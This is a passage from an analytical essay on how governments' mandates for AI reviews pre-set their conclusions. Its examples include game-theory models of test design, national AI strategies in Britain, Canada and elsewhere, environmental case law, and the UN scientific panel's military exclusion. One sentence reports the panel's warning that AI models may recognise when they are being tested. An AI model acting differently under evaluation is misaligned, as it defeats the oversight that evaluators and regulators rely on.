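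An omission can also serve somebody's interests. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, model a manager who lets a better-informed agent choose from a list of approved actions. The agent prefers more extreme actions than the manager does. If he hides some moderate options, the manager may approve an extreme one that she would otherwise have forbidden, because forbidding it would now leave him too little room to use his knowledge. Their example is a purchasing officer who proposes products for approval. They also cite their own survey of about 1,400 Italian investors, in which less knowledgeable customers reported that advisers offered them fewer and seemingly more extreme products. The survey relies on customers' own accounts, but its results fit the model.

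A decision-maker can reward an adviser for revealing an option, but has to give something up to do so. In an example from *Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2023), a broker knows that the best investment depends on the exchange rate, and the investor doesn't. If the broker keeps quiet, the investor picks one asset, which is worth 3 to the investor and 2 to the broker. If the broker explains, the investor will choose a plan worth 5 to the investor but only 1 to the broker, so the broker keeps quiet. The investor can solve this by promising to stick with the original asset unless the broker agrees to a replacement, so that the broker can't lose by explaining. With these values, the best plan the broker would accept is worth 4 to the investor and 3 to the broker. (Piermont prints a different plan, which would give the investor only 2.) The equivalent for a government would be to give an adviser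 a veto over changes to a policy, but Piermont doubts that a politician drafting legislation could credibly promise that.

### Does the commissioner have to commit in advance?

A common objection to the persuasion model is that it requires an unrealistic degree of commitment. The company has to fix the test design in advance, and the regulator has to trust that the analysts will report the result. If the company could hide a failed test and run another, the regulator would learn less from a pass.

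Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this assumption is a reasonable approximation in several real settings. Researchers must register drug trials before they enrol patients, and tobacco companies commission outside studies whose results would be hard to suppress. A published mandate has a similar effect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) treats scope, terms and disclosure as things the developer and evaluators would need to agree on before an assessment begins. Such an agreement makes the findings more credible, but it also gives the developer a say in which question is asked.

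Later papers have relaxed the assumption. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a sender who commits to one public test but can then run more in private and publish only the favourable results. The receiver does not know how many extra tests are possible. In the example with a 30% prior, the possibility of extra tests makes no difference. The company already has its approval after a pass, and the regulator knows that the system is unsafe after a fail, so no further result would help the company.

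Suspicion matters more if the regulator has a middle option. For example, it might allow a limited release when the chance that the system is safe is between one third and two thirds, and a full release when the chance is higher. A company that has won a limited release would like to run another test in private and publish the result only if the system does well. The regulator knows this, so it treats the lack of further good news as a bad sign and may refuse even the limited release. Dai and colleagues show that the company cannot get the full benefit of its chosen design if the regulator is uncertain enough about how many tests the company can run.

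A sender can sometimes persuade as well without commitment as with it. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) assume that the sender chooses all the tests privately and discloses whichever results it likes, but cannot fake them. In their example, a product has a 50% chance of being good, and the buyer will buy only if that chance rises to at least 75%. A seller who could run only one test would choose one that passes a third of bad products. If the seller instead has an even chance of being able to run another test after each one, the buyer will expect repeated attempts, so the seller has to use a stricter test that passes only a fifth of bad products each time. Over all the attempts, a third of bad products still pass at least once, and the buyer still buys two thirds of the time, as with full commitment.

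This is one possible equilibrium, and it requires that the seller can always run at least one test and that the buyer can respond to unexpected disclosures in a way the seller dislikes. Even so, it weakens the objection considerably, because it shows that a commissioner can sometimes benefit from choosing the question without a binding public mandate.

### What readers can do with a published mandate

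Publishing the mandate helps a trusting reader only if they study it. In the example, informing the regulator this way cuts the company's highest possible approval rate from 100% to 60%. The company can therefore still win approval most of the time, even though the regulator now treats a pass as having an even chance of being right, rather than as proof. Discounting the pass corrects what the regulator infers from the evidence, but it can't supply evidence that the analysts never gathered.

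The regulator could gather more evidence itself. Suppose it checks every system that passes the company's test, and catches one unsafe system in three. If the company didn't expect this check, the regulator removes 10 of the 30 unsafe systems and approves 50 systems, of which 60% are safe. But a company that expected the check could commission a weaker test that lets 45 unsafe systems through. The regulator would then remove 15 and be left with the original 30 safe and 30 unsafe systems. So a check of this strength helps the regulator only if the company doesn't expect it.

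A regulator can do better still by announcing its decision rule first. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that if the receiver can commit to the sender's worst outcome whenever any doubt remains, the sender's best response is to reveal everything. Here the regulator would announce that it will refuse any system not proved safe, and the company would commission the perfect test. In a related result, *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) shows that a receiver facing competing senders can make truthfulness an equilibrium by setting a suitable, partly random decision rule.

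The threat is hard to maintain, though. No real safety test removes all doubt, and the regulator, despite its announcement, would be tempted to approve a system that is 95% likely to be safe. It could move first more practically by writing the test's mandate itself, or at least by specifying the hazards that any acceptable test must cover.

### Rival commissioners

Another commissioner might ask what the first one left out. Suppose 60 systems have passed the company's 3/7 test, half of them are safe, and a consumer group wants the regulator to refuse them. The group could commission a test that identifies 10 of the safe systems with certainty but does not distinguish among the other 50. Only 20 of those 50 (40%) are safe, so the regulator refuses them and approves just the 10. The company then has a reason to commission a further test that identifies more of the safe systems. As long as some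 uncertainty remains, one side can gain by revealing more.

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that if the senders' interests are directly opposed, a single receiver with a finite set of choices always learns enough to make the best decision. Wu and Ye also found in their experiment that two competing senders revealed more in total than one did.

Competition does not always have this effect. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, conclude that its effect on the information revealed is "ambiguous in general". They identify a condition under which competing parties reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever their interests. Roughly, each party must be able, on its own, to add any further information to what the others reveal. A consumer group without access to the AI system doesn't meet this condition, because it can criticise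 the company's test but cannot commission one that would find the faults the company's test missed.

Rivals also need different aims. According to *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), two competing senders can be enough to give the receiver the full benefit of the information, but senders with perfectly aligned objectives act almost like a single sender. Two ministries that both want faster adoption would therefore add little to each other's reviews, whereas a parliamentary committee with its own purpose might add a lot. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) considers rivals that compete to sell something, as AI suppliers do. It finds that each discloses more about its own proposal as the number of rivals grows, but full disclosure arises only in the limit of infinitely many rivals.

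Rivals could also help with missing options, because only one of them has to name an option. Several separate reviews would probably do this better than one large one. In another experiment Gettys describes, people had to guess a student's main subject from the classes the student took. One person's list of possible answers had a 34% chance of containing the right one. The chance was 43% for groups of four who worked together and 54% for the combined lists of four people who worked alone.

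### What the model leaves out

The company gains from a slanted test because the regulator faces a yes-or-no decision with a sharp threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow examine a different case, in which a lobbyist commissions a study for a politician who can set a policy anywhere on a scale. The lobbyist always wants a higher level than the politician does, but the level he wants depends partly on the facts. He gains nothing from a slanted study. He should commission a fully revealing study if his preferred policy moves more than half as much as the socially best one when the facts change, and no study if it moves less than half as much. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that where industries pay for slanted studies, the audience may not be fully rational, the industry may be able to distort the results afterwards, or the payoffs may differ from those in their example. The model therefore fits a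 decision to approve an AI system better than a decision on how much to spend on AI.

It also assumes that everyone agrees on the 30% and knows how often the test passes an unsafe system. For a new kind of AI system, there may be no good estimate of either number. A reader who has the mandate can then see that the test is incomplete, but can't tell whether a pass should count as 50% or 90%.

The analysts in the model only run the test and report the outcome. They cannot add a paragraph about faults the list omits or ask for a different question, as the Pensions Commission did. Real analysts may know that 3/7 of unsafe systems would pass. If they reported that number alongside the result, even a reader who had never seen the mandate would know how much to discount it.

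## Purpose clauses: national AI strategies that settle the goal first

The imaginary health ministry limited its review's conclusions by leaving nurses out of the options to be compared. Governments that order a national AI strategy often limit the conclusions with a purpose clause instead. As in the hospital review, this makes a recommendation to wait less likely, even where the text allows it.

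A purpose clause can also change how reviewers classify evidence. High prices, public distrust and firms that see no use for AI are all possible reasons not to adopt it, but reviewers who are asked how to adopt AI, rather than whether to, would treat them as barriers to remove.

### The British terms, clause by clause

In July 2024, three weeks after Labour won the general election, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write a plan for AI. The terms of reference, in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), are about 300 words long.

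The purpose clause calls for "a roadmap for government to capture the opportunities of AI", to raise growth and productivity and "create tangible benefits for UK citizens". Asking for a roadmap assumes that the goal is already settled. The phrase about benefits is the loosest in the document, and a reviewer could have argued that protecting citizens from harm is also a benefit.

The clause on evidence is broad enough for critics of AI to be heard. Clifford was to consider academic and business research and to interview experts from industry, academia, government, regulators and civil society.

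The next clauses set the task. Clifford had to recommend a plan "to drive growth of the AI sector" and consider how to support adoption. In particular, he had to consider how the United Kingdom can:

- build an AI sector that competes globally;
- adopt AI to increase growth and support the government's five "missions";
- use AI in government to improve people's dealings with the state;
- strengthen the "enablers" of adoption, such as data, infrastructure, procurement and regulatory reforms.

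None of the four questions is about risk or whether some sector should hold back. Regulation appears once, as something that might help adoption.

The remaining clauses cover Clifford's support from civil servants, conflicts of interest and publication. The terms set no deadline, exclude no subject, list no hazards and forbid no kind of recommendation. Clifford could therefore have reached a conclusion such as "schools should wait", although nobody had asked him for one.

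### What Clifford wrote about safety

The published plan, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), does deal with safety. One of the four parts of its first chapter is about "enabling safe and trusted AI development and adoption through regulation, safety and assurance". Clifford listed the AI Safety Institute among the UK's strengths and recommended that the government reduce the security and environmental risks of AI infrastructure. In its response, the government promised to consult on regulating the most powerful models, put the institute on a statutory footing and invest more in AI assurance (checking AI systems), according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

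So a mandate with no question on risk did not keep risk out of the report, but it probably affected the role safety played there. In the chapter's title, safety is something that enables adoption. Clifford's first principle was "Be on the side of innovators", meaning that the government should test every element of the plan by whether it benefits people trying to do new and ambitious things. He also recommended that regulators report each year on how they had enabled growth driven by AI. A decision to stop a harmful product would not count in such a report, even if it was right.

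Clifford did briefly address whether to proceed, although the minister hadn't asked him to. He wrote that the risks from "underinvesting and underpreparing" seemed "much greater than the risks from the opposite", and called investment in AI an asymmetric bet that the country must make. He may well be right, but this judgement takes up only a few lines of the introduction. The opposite of underinvesting is overinvesting, so he was mainly comparing a missed opportunity with wasted money. If the terms had asked him to compare the dangers of faster and slower adoption, he would have had to explain his reasoning.

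Besides cautious options, the plan left out ways to pursue growth outside AI. Oliver Smith, a consultant who broadly welcomed the plan, criticised it in the Future Governance Forum's *The AI opportunity* for "overfitting" its recommendations to AI. As one example, he cited the proposed AI Growth Zones, where developers would get faster planning permission for data centres, and asked why planning reform should not support growth everywhere. The government wanted growth, but it had asked only about growth through AI, so Clifford had little reason to compare data centres with housing or railways. He did note that he had not considered the need for high-performance computing outside AI.

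The technology lawyers' society SCL reported in *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) that the government largely accepted the recommendations. In *Unpacking the UK’s AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the law firm Hogan Lovells saw a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth" in the January 2025 announcement. The government had already written that shift into Clifford's terms six months earlier, before he gathered his evidence.

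### Other national mandates

Governments elsewhere have written purpose clauses of varying strictness. The table compares six mandates, and its fourth column lists options outside each mandate's stated task, most of which the text did not forbid.

| Mandate | Goal | Questions asked | Options left out | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, July 2024 | Capture the opportunities of AI | How to build the sector, adopt AI and remove obstacles | Holding back in some sectors; growth by other means | Not stated | Plan in January 2025, largely accepted |
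| United States, January 2025 | Sustain and enhance "global AI dominance" | How to achieve that policy | Giving up the race; slowing down jointly with rivals | 180 days | Action plan in July 2025 |
| Sweden, December 2023 | Strengthen the development and use of AI, sustainably and safely | What is needed, and which measures would help | Using less AI in some areas | Members reported early, within a year | Roadmap in November 2024; later a strategy to reach the world's top ten |
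| Canada, autumn 2025 | Renew the national strategy and build Canadian leadership | 26 questions under eight themes | Whether to adopt AI | 30 days for the public | Strategy in June 2026, with a target of 60% business adoption |
| Victoria, Australia, 2024 | Support the use of AI while balancing risks and opportunities | Present use, public appetite, good practice, future impact, use in modelling | Changes that would reduce use | Until 31 October 2024 | Report due to the state's Treasurer |
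| Japan, May 2025 | Promote research on AI and its use | What the government's basic plan should contain | Putting limits on AI ahead of promoting it | Not stated | Cabinet plan in December 2025 |

The American goal is the strictest. Executive Order 14179 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave three senior officials 180 days to produce an action plan. The OECD describes the order as a reorientation of federal policy away from risk management. Dominance is harder to reconcile with caution than opportunity is, because a country can only be dominant relative to others. An official could argue that waiting a year would let hospitals capture more of the opportunities of AI, but would find it much harder to present an agreement with China to slow down as a way to enhance American dominance.

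The order justifies dominance as a way to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Officials might have found that pursuing dominance damages one of these, but their task was to achieve the policy. The plan they produced, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), opens by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" that the United States and its allies must win. Three more executive orders accompanied it, covering ideological neutrality in AI, exports and faster building of infrastructure, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

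Even so, the plan has a section on biosecurity and calls for research into how to understand and control AI systems. As in Britain, officials could include any danger that the country can reduce while still racing. Such a goal makes it much harder to address dangers that come from the racing itself, such as developers cutting their tests short.

The Swedish government included safety in the purpose clause of its directive, *Förstärkt AI-förmåga i Sverige* (2023). It asked a commission for measures to strengthen the development and use of AI "in a sustainable and safe way", and wanted the country to seize the opportunities and manage the risks. This wording gave members a textual basis for discussing risk, which Clifford lacked. But when the government announced the commission, it framed the question as how AI could bolster welfare and competitiveness, according to AI Sweden's *Swedish Government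 establishes new AI commission* (2023). AI Sweden is the national centre for applied AI, and its managing director sat on the commission. The commission reported ahead of schedule, and AI Sweden's *The Swedish Government's AI Commission submits its final report* (2024) quotes him as saying that this emphasised the message that Sweden must act urgently.

The Swedish Government mostly dealt with regulation outside the commission. In September 2024, while the commission was still working, it appointed a separate inquiry through *Trygg och tillförlitlig användning av AI* (2024) to examine how national law should adapt to the European Union's AI Act. A second inquiry can answer a question that the first mandate omitted, but this one did so only in part, because it had to fit Swedish law to rules that the EU had already made. The government's action plan for its AI strategy also refers to a council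 whose job includes ensuring that Sweden does not exceed the minimum that EU law requires.

A goal chosen for one document can become the premise of the next. Sweden's AI strategy aims to put the country among the world's ten leading AI nations. The Swedish Government's *En analys av tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen vid myndigheters användning av artificiell intelligens* (2026), issued in September, cites that aim and orders a legal inquiry into how public authorities may use AI and outside cloud services. Four months earlier, the government's *En nationell samordnare för svenska språkmodeller* (2026) appointed a coordinator to speed up the creation of Swedish language models. Neither investigator has a reason to ask whether the top ten is the right ambition. Each mandate is reasonable on its own, but if every inquiry takes the goal from an earlier document, perhaps nobody will ever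 examine it.

The most balanced wording comes from the Australian state of Victoria. The Victorian Government asked its Commissioner for Economic Growth to conduct the *Review of artificial intelligence use in Victoria* and recommend changes that "would support the use of artificial intelligence" in a way that "appropriately balances risks and opportunities". The review had to cover the public's "perceptions, appetite and aspirations" and take account of social and environmental factors. A finding that Victorians did not want AI in some service would have directly answered one of the review's questions. A recommendation to use less AI would have fit the wording about balance, but not the instruction to support use.

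Japan put its goal into a statute in May 2025, when its parliament passed a law to promote AI research and use. The law requires the government to draw up a basic plan, and it also states that AI can help criminals, leak personal information and infringe copyright. The cabinet approved the plan that December, with the aim of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. A goal in a statute is harder to revise than one in a minister's letter, but the legislature has at least debated it in public.

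### Canada: the public objects to the question

In September 2025 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced a task force with 30 days to recommend ways for the country to capitalise on AI, The Logic reported. The task force eventually had 28 members. The industry ministry (ISED) also held a public consultation from 1 to 31 October. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the ministry wanted to know how to accelerate safe adoption, scale up Canadian AI companies, strengthen domestic infrastructure and build "public trust, skills and safety".

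Many of the consultation's 26 questions took the goal for granted. The Canadian Bar Association's *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reproduces them alongside the lawyers' answers. One asked what support would make Canada's AI champions "own the podium". Another asked about the barriers to adoption and how government and industry could "accelerate responsible uptake". The first of three questions under a heading on safety and trust asked how to build public trust while addressing the risks. The section on adoption asked where AI had the greatest potential but did not ask where Canada should do without it.

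In an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), more than 160 organisations and individuals objected to the survey's "leading language, predetermined framing" and its emphasis on business, and to the lack of human rights experts on the task force. They asked the government to extend the deadline to February 2026, rebalance the task force and rewrite the survey, and said they would not take part until it agreed. They argued that the proper question about a technology was "whether its deployment justifies the cost", in human, environmental and democratic terms.

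Not everyone in civil society shared this view. Another letter, *Canada’s Next Chapter in AI*, commended the government for launching the task force and the consultation, and asked for more inclusion. The digital rights group OpenMedia agreed with the critics about the survey but still made a submission.

Despite the boycott, many of those who did respond were sceptical. ISED received about 64,600 answers from more than 11,300 respondents. The ministry itself reported widespread concern about premature deployment, many warnings of an AI bubble, and many calls for strict regulation of generative AI. The Bar Association used a question about trust to argue that Canada should be ready to "prohibit or pause" uses with unacceptable risks, such as live remote biometric surveillance. Evidently, people who can answer in their own words can address whether AI should be used, even when the government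 has asked how to use it.

More seems to have been lost when officials turned the answers into conclusions. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa found calls for regulation throughout the ministry's summary. But its closing section mentioned only regulatory clarity and streamlined frameworks, along with a "general consensus" that trust depends on things like certification standards, audits and AI literacy. She called this a "rather convenient consensus" around where the government was probably heading anyway. The technology news site BetaKit noted in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that the summary also followed the eight themes ISED had chosen beforehand. None of these themes allowed "don't" to be the main finding, so it appeared as a concern within each of them.

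The task force's advice changed in a similar way. Another law professor, Michael Geist, had doubted that the panel would have enough time or a wide enough range of voices. After the reports came out, Geist (2026) concluded in *An Illusion of Consensus* that the members had given candid advice. Some wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt Canadian firms. The government's summary left out most of this disagreement. Geist used ChatGPT and Perplexity to find the themes in the 32 reports, so his method is not obviously better than the ministry's, which also used language models. But the ministry published all the reports, so anyone can check. If he is right, the experts spoke freely under the mandate and whoever summarised their advice softened it, which is closer to suppression than to foreclosure.

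### The rival consultation

The critics then organised their own People's Consultation on AI. It opened on 21 January 2026 and invited views on "whether–and how–AI should be adopted and governed in Canada", according to *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026), a release from ICLMG, a civil liberties coalition that took part. Organisers provided guides so that neighbourhoods and workplaces could hold their own discussions. They accepted submissions until 23 March and sent them to the prime minister and other ministers a week later. The lawyer Cynthia Khoo wrote in a covering letter (forwarded to a mailing list by a participant, Marita, 2026) that these views had been missing from the official exercise because people had stayed out in protest or lacked the capacity to take part. By then the open letter had 275 signatories.

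The consultation drew 65 submissions (Future of Good, *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*, 2026). Several concerned lost jobs and income. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted mandatory human rights assessments of public sector AI systems. One discussion group suggested taxing companies that benefit from AI adoption and considered whether AI could be a shared public good. A Vancouver parents' group complained that the inevitability of AI drove public debate about it. Marita skimmed some of the submissions and found many of the same issues, including regulation, privacy, copyright and the environment.

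The organisers published no joint conclusion on whether Canada should adopt AI. They had asked an open question, but no panel had the job of weighing the submissions and answering it. The submissions were few and self-selected, so they can't show what Canadians would have said in a better survey, and the concerns they raised overlap heavily with those ISED had already recorded. Still, the outcome suggests that rewording the question is only part of the remedy, and that someone also needs the staff, evidence and duty to answer it.

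### "How?" before "Should we?"

The government released ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 4 June 2026. Its central aim is adoption, with a target of raising the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. The first of its six pillars covers protection, including new privacy and online safety laws, a certification scheme for trustworthy products and C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Either the critics had persuaded the government to pay some attention to harm, or it had intended to do so all along.

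In The Walrus's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026), Khoo objected that the government had assumed the only important question was "How?" before the country could consider "Should we?". The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost complained in the same article that the rules for AI were largely voluntary. Other contributors were more positive, at least about the plans to attract talent and build alliances.

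The strategy's treatment of doubts about AI supports Khoo's point. It cites polling that found 34% of Canadians consider AI good for society and 36% consider it harmful, then describes low trust and low literacy as "the binding constraints" on deeper use. It also cites a finding that 78% of firms without AI don't see how it would benefit their goods or services. The government concludes, "That is not resistance; it is a translation problem". This may be true for many firms, but some have presumably looked at the technology and judged correctly that it wouldn't help. A review that had to decide whether 60% was a sensible target would have needed to find out how many firms had judged correctly.

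Justifying safety as a way to build trust also gives a government less reason to investigate dangers the public hasn't noticed. Protecting people from a danger they already fear, such as deepfakes, should make them more willing to use AI. A danger they haven't noticed doesn't reduce their trust, but investigating it and publishing the result might. The Canadian strategy does fund work on emerging risks, but that work is easier to justify as protection than as a way to increase adoption.

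A committee of the Senate of Canada may still consider the excluded question. It is studying the "risks, benefits and social impact" of AI and must report by the end of 2026, when the government will have had its adoption target for six months.

### A legal test for purposes that are too narrow

American judges have dealt with the same problem in environmental law for decades. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency planning a major project with significant environmental effects must publish a statement that compares the proposal with reasonable alternatives. The agency first describes the project's "purpose and need", and an alternative counts as reasonable only if it would serve that purpose. An agency that wants a particular dam can therefore define the purpose so that only that dam would serve it. Opponents can challenge the definition in court.

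In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), a cargo airline wanted to move its hub from Fort Wayne, Indiana, to Toledo, Ohio. The Federal Aviation Administration defined its goal as helping to launch a cargo hub in Toledo and so helping the city's economy. It examined only two options in detail, approving the expansion of Toledo's airport and doing nothing. Local residents argued that the agency should have considered other airports. The appeals court said that an agency may not define its objectives so narrowly that only one option could meet them, which would make the study "a foreordained formality", or so broadly that the alternatives become endless. The majority accepted the agency's goal, although no other city could have met it. One judge dissented on this point because he thought the agency had deferred too readily to the airline's choice of site.

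The court in *Simmons v. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997) was stricter. The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply water to itself and a neighbouring water district. The Corps defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source, and never seriously examined whether two separate sources might be better. The judges warned that an agency could evade the law by contriving "a purpose so slender" that it excluded the competing alternatives by definition. They held that the general goal was to supply water to both communities, and that a single reservoir was one way to do this, which the Corps had to justify rather than assume.

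This distinction applies well to AI strategies. In the British terms of reference, growth and better public services correspond to the water, and AI to the reservoir. Under *Simmons*, Clifford would have had to consider other ways to increase growth. Under *Burlington*, a government that wants an AI plan may ask for one. The two cases differ over how far behind a proposal an analyst should look for its real purpose, and neither court gave a formula for deciding.

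Judges are now less likely to intervene. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a Utah basin, the Supreme Court told courts to defer substantially to agencies as long as their choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". *Simmons* still stands, because the dispute was over whether the agency had to study the effects of more drilling and refining, not over the railway's purpose. But the Court's reasoning applies generally to how agencies decide the scope of their studies, so a challenge like the one in *Simmons* would probably be harder to win today.

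Even when judges are lenient, the environmental procedure requires the agency to include "no action" among the alternatives. In Toledo this option was certain to be rejected because it would not launch a cargo hub. But the agency still had to describe what would happen without the project, so readers could see how much extra noise would come with the new jobs. None of the six AI mandates required an equivalent comparison.

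### The defence from democratic authority

A government can reply that choosing the goal is its job. Voters elect ministers to decide what the country should pursue and can remove them if they choose badly, but nobody elected Clifford or the members of the Canadian task force. If experts could reopen the goal whenever they were asked about the means, an advisory report might bring back a defeated party's policy. On this view, a purpose clause keeps the choice of goal with elected ministers. It is also honest, because a minister who has already decided to promote AI misleads people by asking them whether to promote it.

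This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a stated goal is improper in itself. It applies best to real choices between values, such as how much privacy to give up for better medical research. Evidence can inform such a choice but can't settle it, and a panel of computer scientists has no special authority over it.

Settling the goal first works less well when the goal is really a means to something else, as AI adoption usually is. The British government wanted adoption for growth and better services, the Canadian government expects it to bring jobs and productivity, and the American order calls for dominance "in order to" achieve other things. Whether adoption will bring these benefits is partly a question of fact, which winning an election does not settle. Vass Bednar, who runs a Canadian policy institute, told The Walrus that Canada's strategy takes it "largely on faith" that adoption will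 lead to prosperity. A government is entitled to act on that belief, but if it writes the belief into a review's mandate as a goal, it cannot cite the resulting report as evidence that the belief is true.

Ministers also need to know the likely consequences of their goals before they can choose between them sensibly. An adviser who reports how much electricity a 60% adoption target would require, or how many clerks it would displace, leaves the minister free to keep the target. So the democratic argument supports a rule that experts should not replace the government's goal with their own, but it gives no reason to stop them from reporting the goal's consequences or saying that another policy would achieve it better.

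A defender could answer that other bodies may provide this information, and that a government is entitled to divide the work among them. Britain had a safety institute, Sweden had a second inquiry and Canada had a Senate committee. Whether this division leaves a gap depends on what those bodies are allowed to examine.

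## Limits on subject and on advice: the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The United Nations studies civilian and military AI separately. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI that excludes civilian uses. Eight months later it created a scientific panel on AI whose terms exclude military uses and bar it from prescribing policy. The International AI Safety Report, a second international assessment, also makes no recommendations and covers only some kinds of AI.

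An output rule, which bars a kind of statement, is usually less of a problem for readers than a scope exclusion, which bars a whole subject. Readers can often supply the missing statement themselves if the evidence is in the report, but they can do much less about a subject that nobody examined.

### How the military limit reached the Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and report once a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. In September 2024, governments agreed to create the panel as part of the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital technology. They negotiated its terms of reference in 2025.

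The words "non-military domain" come from the Compact. In June 2024, the second draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) applied them to cybersecurity work, such as training officials. In the next draft, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), they moved to the opening paragraphs and covered every action that governments undertook in the Compact, including the creation of the Panel.

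The first papers on the Panel's own terms were more open. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which collected governments' ideas in February 2025, contained no military limit. Nor did the operative paragraphs of the first full draft, which the International Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reproduced in its comments (ICC (2025) was mainly concerned that the Panel should do no new research). The limit then tightened over three drafts that summer:

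- The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, from 4 June, mentioned the non-military domain only to describe what the Compact covered.
- The third revision of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, from 24 June, applied the phrase to the new resolution itself.
- The fourth revision of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, from 17 July, applied it to "the activities of the Panel" and to those of the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting on AI governance where the Panel presents its report.

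The General Assembly kept this last wording in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Under the third revision, members could have argued that a resolution about civilian AI still left an independent panel free to discuss military uses that affect civilians, but the fourth revision ruled out that argument. The clause is in the preamble, which normally gives a resolution's background rather than its orders, but it is hard to read as background because it limits the Panel's activities.

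Delegations had little time to react to the fourth revision. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain who led the talks, circulated it under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline, in this case one o'clock the next afternoon. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by a civil society project, identified a change to a different paragraph as the main substantive one. The talks continued, and delegations rewrote that paragraph and some of the rules on appointing members, but they did not change the military limit. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August.

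None of these documents names a government that asked for the limit. The final draft came from the UN General Assembly's president, so it has no national sponsor. In June, *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), an article by the digital rights group Global Partners Digital, reported that the G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, could not support the second revision. The objections it described concerned help for developing countries and the leading role of governments, not military AI. The article also warned that the non-military wording might exclude many "dual-use" systems, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. At that point the wording still described only the Compact, so the group had read it more strictly than the text required, but the next two drafts confirmed its reading.

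Governments had practical reasons to want a limit. They keep most information about military AI secret, so 40 outside scientists would have had little to work with. Governments were also already discussing the subject elsewhere, and a broader mandate might have prevented the resolution from passing unanimously. These motives are conjecture, though they would explain why nobody seems to have opposed the clause.

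### How the Panel applied it

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The members explain that they did not address military AI or lethal autonomous weapons because the resolution excludes both subjects from their mandate. They say it also excludes the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain.

The resolution doesn't mention chemical or biological weapons, so this addition is the members' own interpretation. It is reasonable, because an army that used AI to design a pathogen would be using it for a military purpose. The members kept misuse by non-state actors within their scope, but listed it among the questions they could not yet answer confidently. According to the studies they cite, AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents. But the members judged that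 the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, remain poorly understood.

Whether a danger falls within the mandate therefore depends on who poses it. A model that could help a terrorist group make a pathogen could also help a government's weapons programme, and a test of the model's abilities would be relevant to both. The Panel can report the test but cannot consider what a state would do with such a model, although a state has far more money, laboratories and trained staff than a terrorist group. The members did at least declare the omission, so a careful reader knows that their account of biological risk excludes military use.

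### Dual-use questions between the two resolutions

The earlier resolution, 79/239, is the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). It covers military AI from the first design work to decommissioning and "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". The dangers it lists include an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and the spread of the technology to non-state actors.

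The two resolutions nominally cover every use of AI, military and non-military, but many systems aren't built specifically for either. A company can build a general-purpose model for office work, and an army can later adapt it to summarise intelligence for commanders. The Panel warns that models may recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the test results less reliable. It can explain this problem for civilian users but can't assess what it would mean for the commanders. Diplomats working under resolution 79/239 can discuss the commanders' system, but the fault arose when the company trained the model as a civilian product.

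Military rivalry could also make civilian AI more dangerous. If two governments each fear that the other will get a more capable model first, they may press their companies to release models sooner, with less testing. The rivalry falls under one resolution and the rushed releases under the other. Cyberattacks are also hard to classify, because a military unit can use AI to shut down a civilian power station. The Panel's passage on its mandate doesn't specify whether such an attack counts as military or civilian. Each body can study its own part of these problems, but nobody has the job of combining the two.

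Military AI also has no equivalent of the Panel. Resolution 79/239 asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, and to invite views from scientists, companies and others. The resulting report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), summarises what governments submitted "without prejudice to their individual positions". It is useful for learning what governments think, but they are unlikely to volunteer evidence that their own systems are unsafe.

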